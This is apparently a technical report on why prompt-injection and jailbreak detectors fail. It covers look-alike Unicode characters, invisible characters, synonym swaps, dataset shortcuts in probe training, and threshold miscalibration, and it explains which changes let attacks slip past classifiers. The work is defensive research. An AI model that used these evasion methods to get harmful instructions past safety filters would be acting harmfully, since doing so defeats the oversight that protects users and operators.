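Morris and colleagues tested two methods of fooling classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. Both methods replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. For each combination of method and dataset, the researchers selected 100 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier. Ten crowd workers rated each review by their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the changes preserved the meaning.

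The average ratings were 3.28 for one method and 2.70 for the other. Morris and colleagues had proposed a minimum of 4, meaning that people on average at least agree. But on average only about five of the ten judges chose the most common rating, so the result in a borderline case depends partly on who judges it.

Other crowd workers read a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews and tried to identify the ones a computer had altered. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals, so they were right 69.2% of the time overall, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers ran this test for only one of the methods and only on short reviews, because judging long texts takes much more time.

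The researchers then used human ratings to set stricter limits. People generally accepted a replacement only if the similarity between the two words was at least 0.9 and the similarity between the two sentences at least 0.98. With these limits and an automatic grammar check, the average meaning ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the method could fool the classifier on only 5–15% of texts, depending on the dataset, down from 85–95%. When the researchers dropped only the limit on word similarity, that share rose to 53–87%, because much of the original success had come from poor synonyms.

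In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found much the same. They asked 378 adults about more than 3,000 review texts of up to 50 words, including some altered by nine word-replacement methods. Each participant first judged five originals and five altered texts without knowing which was which. They then saw four more altered texts, first with the number of changed words shown and later next to the originals.

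Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals, close to the figures that Morris and colleagues reported. In the altered texts they suspected, they identified 45.28% of the changed words. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

Many of the changes also altered what people understood. Participants correctly labeled 88.78% of the original texts as positive or negative, but only 71.86% of the altered ones. For two of the methods, the figure was 55.4%, only slightly better than guessing. If people read an altered positive review as negative, a classifier that also labels it negative hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Similarly, a detector that passes a reworded attack may be right if the rewording removed the harmful request.

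Texts with more changed words looked more suspicious, but people were no more likely to give them the wrong label. Limiting the number of changed words can therefore make altered texts look more natural, but it doesn't ensure that they keep their meaning.

Morris and colleagues recommend automatic grammar checks because grammar follows rules. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found that a popular checker reported errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while people thought the changes had introduced errors in 40.6%. Clarity predicted suspicion better than grammar did. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

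Most of these methods' word changes were therefore not imperceptible, and a high success rate against a classifier means little unless someone has checked that the meaning stayed the same. Still, participants in the larger study did not suspect about 40% of the altered texts, and some changes fooled the classifiers even under the stricter limits. One of these changed only "film" to "films" and switched the classifier's verdict on a review from negative to positive.

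These percentages don't carry over directly to prompt detectors, because a single odd synonym can reverse the subtle sentiment of a review, while an instruction may survive clumsier rewording. Neither study tested encoding changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level changes because people easily spot misspellings and spell checkers can often undo them, but neither reason applies to invisible characters.

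### When nobody looks

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that tests of altered text need human judges unless the target system neither involves nor affects people. Agents affect people but often process text that nobody reads. An agent may fetch a web page, pass it through a detector and act on it before the user sees any of it. Whether a person would find the text suspicious then makes no difference to the attacker.

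In jailbreaks and direct injections, the person who sees the altered text is usually the attacker, who already knows about the change. Natural-looking text helps the attacker somewhat when an employee reviews messages or an operator audits the logs. Otherwise, the altered text only has to make sense to the protected model.

For prompt detectors, the most direct test of whether an altered instruction has kept its meaning is therefore whether the protected model still follows it. Biswas measured both the detector's verdict and the model's behaviour on unaltered injections, and the same experiment would work for altered ones. Human judges are still useful for checking whether the request itself has changed, because a model might follow an altered instruction and do something harmless that the original did not ask for.

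### Converting text to a standard form

Developers can reverse many changes of encoding before a detector scores the text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look the same, like the two versions of é. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that represent the same thing but may look or behave differently, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

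Unicode defines four normalisation forms, each of which replaces equivalent character sequences with one standard sequence. NFC and NFD apply only canonical equivalence, while NFKC and NFKD also apply compatibility equivalence.

| Form | é | Superscript 5 |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | One code point | Remains superscript |
| NFD | e plus an accent | Remains superscript |
| NFKC | One code point | Becomes an ordinary 5 |
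| NFKD | e plus an accent | Becomes an ordinary 5 |

All four Unicode normalisation forms leave the Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode treats it as a different character from the Latin a. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that look-alike letters fooled a detector of machine-written text 41% of the time, whether or not NFKC was applied. Normalisation needs a separate step for characters that look alike but are not equivalent.

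### Detecting look-alike characters

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* provides a table of confusable characters and a procedure for comparing strings. Software decomposes each string with NFD, removes characters that normally have no visible effect, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alikes, and applies NFD again. Two strings are confusable if they produce the same result, called a skeleton. The procedure also accounts for right-to-left scripts.

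Browsers and account systems can use skeletons to detect imitations of names. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "paypal" spelled with a Cyrillic letter has the same skeleton as the genuine name. A skeleton can't serve as a cleaned version of the text, because it changes ordinary characters too. It turns the digit 1 into a lowercase l, for example, which is harmless in a comparison but would damage a bank statement. The Consortium says that skeletons are not intended for display and that the comparison can sometimes group too many characters together.

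A technical blog post, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, also warns that the table is for detection rather than normalisation. The two standards map 31 characters differently, so applying both can give different results depending on the order. A smaller table of expected substitutions is easier to check.

### What cleaning fixes

Let c be a function that cleans a text, x an attack that the detector blocks after cleaning, and x′ an altered version of the attack. If cleaning turns both into the same string, the detector must give them the same score:

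c(x′) = c(x), so s(c(x′)) = s(c(x)) ≥ t

This holds for any detector with a fixed scoring function, even one that wasn't trained on the altered version. But it applies only to changes that c undoes completely. If cleaning leaves even a few unusual characters behind, the detector may still give a different score.

Shill and Nandi measured how much of the original text they could restore by cleaning the altered version. They removed invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, then applied NFKC normalization. The overlap columns give the share of three-character sequences that the altered text had in common with the original.

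| Change | Overlap before cleaning | Overlap after cleaning | Documents restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Look-alike letters | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0% |

After cleaning, all nine detectors recovered their original performance on documents with invisible characters. The detector that had wrongly flagged 98% of the altered human-written documents flagged 1% after cleaning. For look-alike letters, the share of machine-written documents that the detectors caught returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Only 31% of those documents were restored exactly, because the table lacked one look-alike of the capital I.

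The full Unicode table removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the small one, but detection did not improve. The full table also changed 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3%, and caused additional false alarms for four of the nine detectors, while the small table caused none. All of the documents were in English, so the experiment did not measure the damage in other languages.

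The repair also works for prompt classifiers. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety classifier for Polish, used 520 prompts and six kinds of character-level change. Cleaning reduced the average share of predictions flipped by these changes from 8.7% to 3.0%, and from 5.5% to zero for look-alike letters alone. The study describes its test as a partly closed loop because it covered only changes the researchers could generate themselves, so an attacker who adapts to the cleaning might do better.

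Cleaning the training data, however, can leave a detector with fewer examples of altered text to learn from. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained a detector of machine-written text on a collection that included altered copies of many documents. Cleaning turned some of the copies back into exact duplicates, and removing the duplicates deleted 35.4% of the texts in a sample.

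Mady and colleagues compared all four combinations of raw or cleaned training data with raw or cleaned test texts, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector caught 96.57% of machine-written texts when they cleaned only the test texts, 94.52% when they cleaned both, 93.78% when they cleaned neither, and 79.48% when they cleaned only the training data. A developer who cleans the training data but forgets to clean incoming text can therefore catch fewer machine-written texts than one who cleans neither.

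### Giving both models the same text

Cleaning only the detector's copy creates a new mismatch, because the detector scores one text while the protected model acts on another. The detector can't respond to deleted characters, even if they affect how the model interprets the text. Sending the same cleaned text to both models prevents this, although their tokenisers will still divide it differently.

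Deleting unusual characters can also destroy evidence. Many invisible characters in an English email are suspicious even if the visible message seems harmless. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text, raising an alert when cleaning has removed control characters, and logging every character removed or replaced. It also recommends testing whether the safety tokeniser and the production tokeniser handle Unicode the same way.

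Applications often assemble a prompt from several pieces, so it matters when they normalise the text. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalised strings does not always produce a normalised string. For example, one piece might end with a letter and the next begin with an accent that combines with it. A normalised string stays normalised when it is cut into pieces, so developers should normalise the assembled text before dividing it into segments for a detector such as Prompt Guard 2.

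### What cleaning costs multilingual users

A character that looks suspicious in English may be necessary in another language. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names" without it, so removing the character leaves no obvious error. In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains an invisible joiner, and the first word looks wrong without it. Some Malayalam words also need such characters.

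The cleaning procedure that Mady and colleagues used removes every character in Unicode's "format" category, including these joiners. It also strips combining marks, so it would turn "café" into "cafe". They tested it only on English. In a multilingual assistant, it would damage correctly typed text before the model received it.

Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes causes a similar problem. Polish and English messages seldom need Cyrillic letters, but Russian is written in them, and only some have Latin look-alikes. A simple replacement would therefore turn ordinary Russian words into mixtures of two alphabets. The tokeniser would then split familiar words into rare fragments, which is the problem cleaning is supposed to solve. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a collection of 5,717 safety-test prompts in Kazakh, uses the milder NFC form. Kazakh has several Cyrillic letters of its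 own, and according to the project, encoding them inconsistently can disrupt text matching and later processing.

NFKC also causes problems regardless of language, such as turning 10⁵ into 105. The Unicode standard says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" because they can remove distinctions that affect meaning.

More selective rules would do less damage. A developer could replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. The rule should apply to individual words because legitimate sentences also mix alphabets, as when a Russian sentence contains an English product name. The developer could also keep invisible joiners only where a script needs them. The Unicode Consortium provides rules for where joiners belong, though it wrote them for names and other identifiers rather than whole documents.

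Another option is to send both models lightly cleaned text, have the detector also score a heavily cleaned copy, and use the higher score. The protected model would receive readable text in every language, and an attacker would have to lower both scores. But harmless text would also have two chances to exceed the threshold, so the developer would have to adjust the threshold and measure the false-positive rate separately for each language.

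### Why cleaning cannot undo a change of wording

Cleaning works when a fixed rule can recover the original characters. For example, a Cyrillic а in the middle of an English word almost certainly stands for a Latin a. No such rule exists for wording, because a synonym is itself a normal word. To handle rewordings the same way, the cleaning function would have to turn every phrasing of a request into the same string without merging requests that mean different things.

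Mady and colleagues found that cleaning improved detection for only two of twelve kinds of change, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. In Shill and Nandi's test, one leading detector caught 74% of machine-written texts, but only 30% after about a fifth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and cleaning restored none of the original documents.

Shill and Nandi also tried rewriting every document with a paraphrasing model before scoring it, hoping to prevent an attacker from controlling the final wording. They generated five paraphrases of each document, but the AUC of one detector on otherwise unaltered text fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because paraphrasing hid the style that the detector relied on. The approach might work better for prompt detectors, which look for instructions rather than a writer's style, since a good paraphrase should preserve the instructions. The detector would still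 need to recognise an attack in whatever wording the paraphrasing model produced, and its ability to do so depends on the phrasings in its training data.

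## How training data creates blind spots

Training adjusts a detector until it separates the attacks in its training data from the harmless texts. If a simpler sign than the attacker's intent separates them, the detector will often rely on that sign. It will then do well on new texts from the same sources but miss attacks from elsewhere that lack the sign.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its answers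 were no better than guesses. It had learned to classify by position, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should use shape instead.

They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. By combining the hospital's identity with its pneumonia rate, the classifier made fairly good predictions while learning little about pneumonia.

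Testing on randomly chosen scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut works on those scans too. To expose it, the test data must differ systematically from the training data. Collecting more training data doesn't reliably help, since even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

### Why collections of attacks invite shortcuts

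Developers of prompt detectors typically combine several public datasets of attacks with several of harmless text. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity assembled such a collection from 18 datasets, with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include jailbreaks, injections, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two similar password datasets for most of the tests, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious texts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

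The source of a text can therefore reveal its label. One of the harmless datasets consists of 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier that recognised the style of these emails could label them all correctly without checking for hidden instructions. It would then have a blind spot for injections in emails written in that style.

About 61% of the texts come from datasets in which every text has the same label. A classifier that recognised each text's dataset and always gave that dataset's more common label would be right on about 90% of the collection. A classifier that labelled every text harmless would be right on only 53%.

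Other misleading patterns can occur in many datasets, so mixing sources does not remove them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) lists three in the data for training models to resist injections. Attacks often contain stock phrases that rarely appear in the harmless examples. Injected instructions tend to come at the end of the input, and security tasks such as checking permissions are more common among the attacks. An attack without these features can look more like the harmless training examples than the malicious ones.

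### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Testers often use five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the texts and divide them into five parts, then train a classifier on four and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set. Since every part contains texts from nearly every dataset, a classifier that has learned to recognise which dataset a text came from has an advantage in every round.

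Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes that advantage away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside every text from one dataset, such as the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench.
2. Train a new classifier on the other 16 datasets.
3. Score the texts that were set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other datasets, then calculate the AUC from all 105,000 scores together.

Each text gets its score from a classifier trained without that text's dataset. The method comes from domain generalisation, the study of how models perform on data from new sources. Fomin applied it to individual datasets of prompt attacks.

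The classifiers in the main experiments were logistic-regression probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, their input was the 4,096 values that the model's last layer computes at the end of the user's message. For the other three language models, Fomin used the layer and token position that gave the best accuracy on left-out datasets. Using the left-out data to make this choice probably inflates the results for those three models slightly.

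### How much cross-validation overstates performance

Cross-validation made all four sets of probes look almost perfect.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points rather than 16.5, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The cross-validation results alone gave no reason to expect the Qwen probes to do so much worse than the others on new datasets. The official test sets that six of the datasets provide did not reveal the problem either. The Llama probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on them because their texts came from the same sources as the training data.

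Neither a larger language model nor a more flexible classifier closed the gap. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.910 on left-out datasets, about the same as those on the 8B model. A small neural network can learn more complicated rules than a logistic regression, but one trained on the 8B model's activations reached only 0.841.

The effect varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it was trained on other emails from that dataset, and 17.4% when the dataset was left out of training. Accuracy on the mixed dataset jayavibhav fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while accuracy on SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. These comparisons are approximate because the two tests used different samples from each dataset.

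Detection rates varied widely even between similar kinds of attack. When each dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, it caught 98.9%, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A detector's average on left-out datasets is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular new one.

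The gap in AUC also understates the problem for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 datasets and measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Its basic probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 77.7% of the attacks in AdvBench but only 4.9% of those in a dataset of password-extraction attempts. Average recall over the nine datasets with attacks was about 31%, although the average AUC was about 0.90.

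Part of the gap in *When Benchmarks Lie* may come from probes scoring on different scales. The pooled AUC compares texts scored by 17 different probes. If one probe gives higher scores than another to both attacks and harmless texts, the pooled AUC can fall even though both probes rank their own texts correctly. This matters less in cross-validation, where the probes learn from very similar data. The best threshold for individual left-out datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so the scales probably differed.

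Scale cannot explain everything, though. The AUC within each left-out dataset, which uses scores from a single probe, ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a dataset of indirect injections in emails, tables and code. The probe ranked the BIPIA texts poorly, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

The gap averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets, so the datasets with only one label do not account for all of it. Duplicates probably inflated the leave-one-dataset-out results. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, so some of the held-out texts were also in the probe's training data.

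Other researchers have found similar unevenness with different detectors. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained two detectors on one dataset at a time and tested them on others, for a total of 12 combinations. One detector was more accurate in eight combinations and the other in four. When both were trained on the TomGibbs dataset, the first led by 9.59 points on one test set and 5.74 on another, but its average lead across all 12 combinations was only 1.59 points. A comparison on a single new dataset could easily have exaggerated the difference or made the other detector look better.

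Some evaluations now include the leave-one-dataset-out test but do not use it for their main result. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a detector on 16 public benchmarks, reports headline figures from five-fold cross-validation and uses the leave-one-dataset-out test as one of several diagnostic checks.

### Recognising the source

A probe can use a text's dataset as a shortcut only if the activations encode which dataset the text came from. To check whether they do, Fomin trained another classifier to predict each text's dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time on the same last-layer activations that the main Llama probe used.

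The classifier did even better on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given token. Researchers hope each number will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or foreign-language text. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B produces 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at each token. From these, the classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

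The result shows only that the probes could have used the shortcut. Datasets will always be somewhat recognisable, since a business email differs from a trivia question in topic, length and layout. Geirhos and colleagues suggest using a similar classifier to check whether two datasets differ. A developer can run one before training a detector to see how easily it tells the sources apart.

### Measuring dependence on one dataset

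To find the features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder's features. If a feature is a sign of attacks in general, its learned weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from the training data. The retention of feature j measures this:

r_j = min over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

Here w_j is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training on all of them except dataset i. Fomin sets negative results to 0 and caps results at 2. A retention near 1 means the weight never falls much when a dataset is missing. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less.

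In an invented example, dataset A contains English jailbreaks and ordinary questions, B contains harmless emails, and C contains jailbreaks in several languages. Positive weights indicate "attack" and negative weights indicate "harmless".

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| Email header | −2.0 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.9 | 0.15 |
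| Non-English text | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

The role-play feature keeps at least 90% of its weight. The email feature keeps only 15% without B, because B supplied nearly all the evidence that an email header means a text is harmless. The language feature changes sign without C, so its smallest ratio is −0.4 and its retention is set to 0. A detector with these weights would flag emails too rarely and non-English text too often.

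Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this measure. For Gemma-3-27B, 22 of 50 (44%) were. These shares depend strongly on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the Llama share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%. The Llama share also varies with the number of features included, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. Dependence on single datasets was clearly common, but the exact share depends on these two choices.

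Six of the 14 shortcuts looked like genuine signs of an attack because they were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious texts as in harmless ones. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. The other eight were active at similar rates in both kinds of text, so a simple check could have raised doubts about them. This split again depends on the cut-off, and other reasonable ratios put between one and 11 of the 14 in the group that looked genuine.

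Retention measures how much a feature depends on any single dataset, so low retention can suggest that the feature is a misleading shortcut but doesn't prove it. If only one dataset contains injections in tool outputs, a feature that detects them correctly will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out. A feature can also lose weight to a closely related one. A misleading phrase that appears in every attack dataset, however, will have high retention, because leaving out any one dataset makes little difference.

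Fomin also uses retention to explain individual verdicts. A feature's contribution to the score is its value times its weight, and multiplying this by its retention moves dataset-dependent features down the ranking. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 texts. The promoted features had higher retention, but this follows almost directly from the formula. Fomin did not test whether people found the new explanations more useful.

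### Testing whether the shortcuts cause the gap

If a few shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should improve the probe on left-out datasets. Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe's features, and the average AUC on left-out mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. The AUC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another.

Fomin concludes that other features carry much of the same information and does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. David and Fomin repeat this in their follow-up. The experiment is evidence against a handful of bad features causing the gap. It is much weaker evidence against dataset recognition spread across many features, because removing 14 of 131,072 features probably leaves plenty of clues to a text's source.

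Experiments that edit the text give more direct evidence that surface features affect a classifier's output. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. They then had a language model replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmless. When the language model also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%.

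The probe had evidently learned to treat AdvBench's phrasing as a sign of harm. Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, usually with over 95% accuracy. But each of these classifiers was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, which makes it unusually easy to rely on which dataset a prompt came from. A probe trained on 16 datasets must handle more varied phrasing.

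Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran a similar test on released detectors, using harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. Removing those words reduced the share of prompts that ProtectAI's detector blocked from 53.9% to 23.8%, and the share that Prompt Guard 2 blocked from 11.5% to 1.7%. The share that deepset's detector blocked fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%, so that detector must have been reacting mainly to something else.

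Both experiments concern false alarms, whereas most of this report's blind spots are missed attacks. A detector that overreacts to certain phrases may also depend on them to recognise real attacks, but testing this requires attacks as well as harmless texts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a procedure that could help, in which a language model suggests surface patterns in a classifier's training data and writes a true-or-false test for each. Edited copies of the texts then show whether changing a pattern changes the classifier's decision. Running such a procedure on left-out datasets would show how many errors each pattern causes, which retention cannot show.

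### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on its sources, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the network so that a second network cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
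| Weight each text by 1 / size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each text by 1 / square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless texts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

These appear to be changes in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so the two are not exactly comparable. Still, no remedy helped by even one point. Fomin did not search all possible settings, and the method with a second network gave results that varied between runs. That method improved accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but reduced it on the password attacks by 9.

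The makeup of the collection helps explain why hiding a text's source is so difficult. If a dataset contains only attacks, knowing that a text came from it is enough to label the text. The label also partly identifies the source, because a malicious text can't have come from any of the five harmless datasets. Removing every trace of the source would therefore also remove information about whether the text is an attack.

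The results of removing 16 directions from the activations fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points. About 9.2% of the probe's weight lay in the removed directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones, so the signals for "attack" and for the dataset overlap far more than expected by chance. But more than 90% of the probe's weight lay elsewhere, so the overlap alone may not explain the gap.

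### Other explanations

A detector can also fail on a new dataset because its training data didn't include the kinds of attacks found there. Developers can fill this gap in coverage by adding examples of those attacks. If the detector fails because it relies on a shortcut, they may instead need to add harmless examples that share the misleading feature.

Fomin tested coverage by leaving every dataset of one kind out of training. When Fomin trained the probe without either of the two datasets of harmful requests, its accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when only one was left out. Training on each dataset had evidently helped the probe with the other. For jailbreaks, however, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and for indirect injections from 62.3% to 61.6%.

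Training on one collection of indirect injections thus helped little with the others on average. Accuracy on LLMail even rose by 9.9 points when the other two collections were also removed from the training data. Datasets that people would put in the same category can evidently require quite different features, so a developer who adds some indirect injections to the training data can't assume that the detector now covers indirect injections in general.

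The datasets may also differ in what they label malicious. The collection gives the same label to a plainly worded request for dangerous information and to a harmless-sounding instruction hidden in an email, so a rule that works for one may be wrong for the other. Fomin did not measure how much of the gap comes from these labelling differences.

Blind spots may also come from how the language model represents attacks. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin calculated the direction in the model's activations that leads from harmless texts to attacks. In Gemma-4-12B, the average cosine similarity between these directions was only 0.18, but it rose to 0.90 when they added a short instruction to classify the input. With the instruction, a direction calculated from all but one source separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless texts with an AUC of 0.93, up from 0.74 without it.

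This suggests that the Gemma model contained useful information about the attacks, but not in a form that let a simple probe generalize to new sources. The same instruction improved the trained probes' average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well by this measure. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap, and they can't yet explain why asking the model to classify inputs has this effect.

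The size of the gap is therefore better established than its cause. The probes could identify which dataset an input came from, and directly editing inputs shows that surface features can control a detector's verdict. But nobody has shown what share of the errors on left-out datasets comes from shortcuts, missing coverage, inconsistent labels or how the language model represents its input.

### Ordinary shift and deliberate search

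Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures the effect of distribution shift, using the attacks in the held-out dataset unchanged. An attacker, however, can try many versions of the same attack and needs only one to score below the detector's threshold.

An attacker who can try several wordings of an attack can have a success rate much higher than the detector's false-negative rate on a dataset. Suppose a detector misses 5% of the attacks in a new dataset, and an attacker has 20 usable wordings of the same attack. If each wording independently had a 5% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one would evade it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Wordings of the same attack are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if the attacker can use the detector's scores to decide what to try next.

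Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as a test on the worst-case data for a particular model. If a change that preserves the meaning flips the model's verdict, they suggest the model may have learned something like a shortcut. The same weakness can therefore show up in both adversarial and leave-one-dataset-out tests. However, Fomin warns that a detector whose scores differ little between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

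The size of the gap also depends on which datasets the tester includes. If several were produced by similar methods, leaving one out still keeps similar data in the training set, and the gap will look too small. If none resembles the text that a deployed detector receives, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

The LLMail attacks come from a contest in which participants adapted their injections to the defences they faced. Fomin's probe missed 28.6% of these attacks when the dataset was left out of its training data. The participants had not written them to evade that probe, so this was not an adaptive evaluation.

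## Why detectors miss attacks with high confidence

An operator can use a detector's score to pass texts that score very low, block those that score very high, and send the rest to a person or a slower model. This works only if the attacks that the detector misses score near the threshold. Biswas tested this on ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and found that the attacks they missed scored close to zero.

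### Carrying one threshold to other kinds of text

Biswas took the thresholds that block 1% of harmless direct prompts and applied them unchanged to other kinds of text. This threshold transport shows what happens when an operator tunes a detector once on a clean benchmark and never adjusts it. All the thresholds were low. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model's was 0.021, for example. The benchmark had only 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on about four high-scoring ones.

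The test used 263 direct injections from the same benchmark, 396 jailbreaks, and 210 indirect injections from BIPIA, each appended to an email or table. Of the indirect injections, 60 inserted harmful content (scams or misinformation). The other 150 were hijacks, which change the assistant's output without asking for anything harmful, for example by making it answer in another language. A fourth dataset contained only harmless prompts, to measure over-defence.

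| Share of attacks missed | Direct | Jailbreak | Indirect, harmful | Indirect, hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

The false-negative rate ranged from 1.0% to 96.7%. All three detectors caught most jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their developers built them to catch, but missed most hijacks. The indirect sets are small, so the rates are uncertain. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the 95% interval is 12% to 33% on the harmful injections and 62% to 77% on the hijacks.

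Distribution shift explains only part of the problem. The detectors also missed more than half of the direct attacks, even though those came from the benchmark used to set the thresholds. The miss rate was only 13 to 16 percentage points higher for hijacks than for direct attacks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed fewer harmful indirect injections than direct ones.

The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model missed more attacks than the larger one in every column, but this may not hold for indirect injections in general. Liu tested both models on a wider selection of BIPIA attacks, with thresholds that blocked 1% of harmless texts, and the smaller model caught 31.7% of the attacks while the larger one caught 10.4%. Biswas's study is a single-author preprint that takes all its indirect injections from one benchmark, so its results need checking against other collections.

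### Severity

The false-negative rate counts a missed attack the same whether it scored just below the threshold or almost zero. Biswas proposes a second measure, severity, to separate the two cases. If M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the score of attack i, then

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), over every attack i in M

Suppose a detector misses three attacks, with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.015. Their average score is 0.006, so the severity is 0.994.

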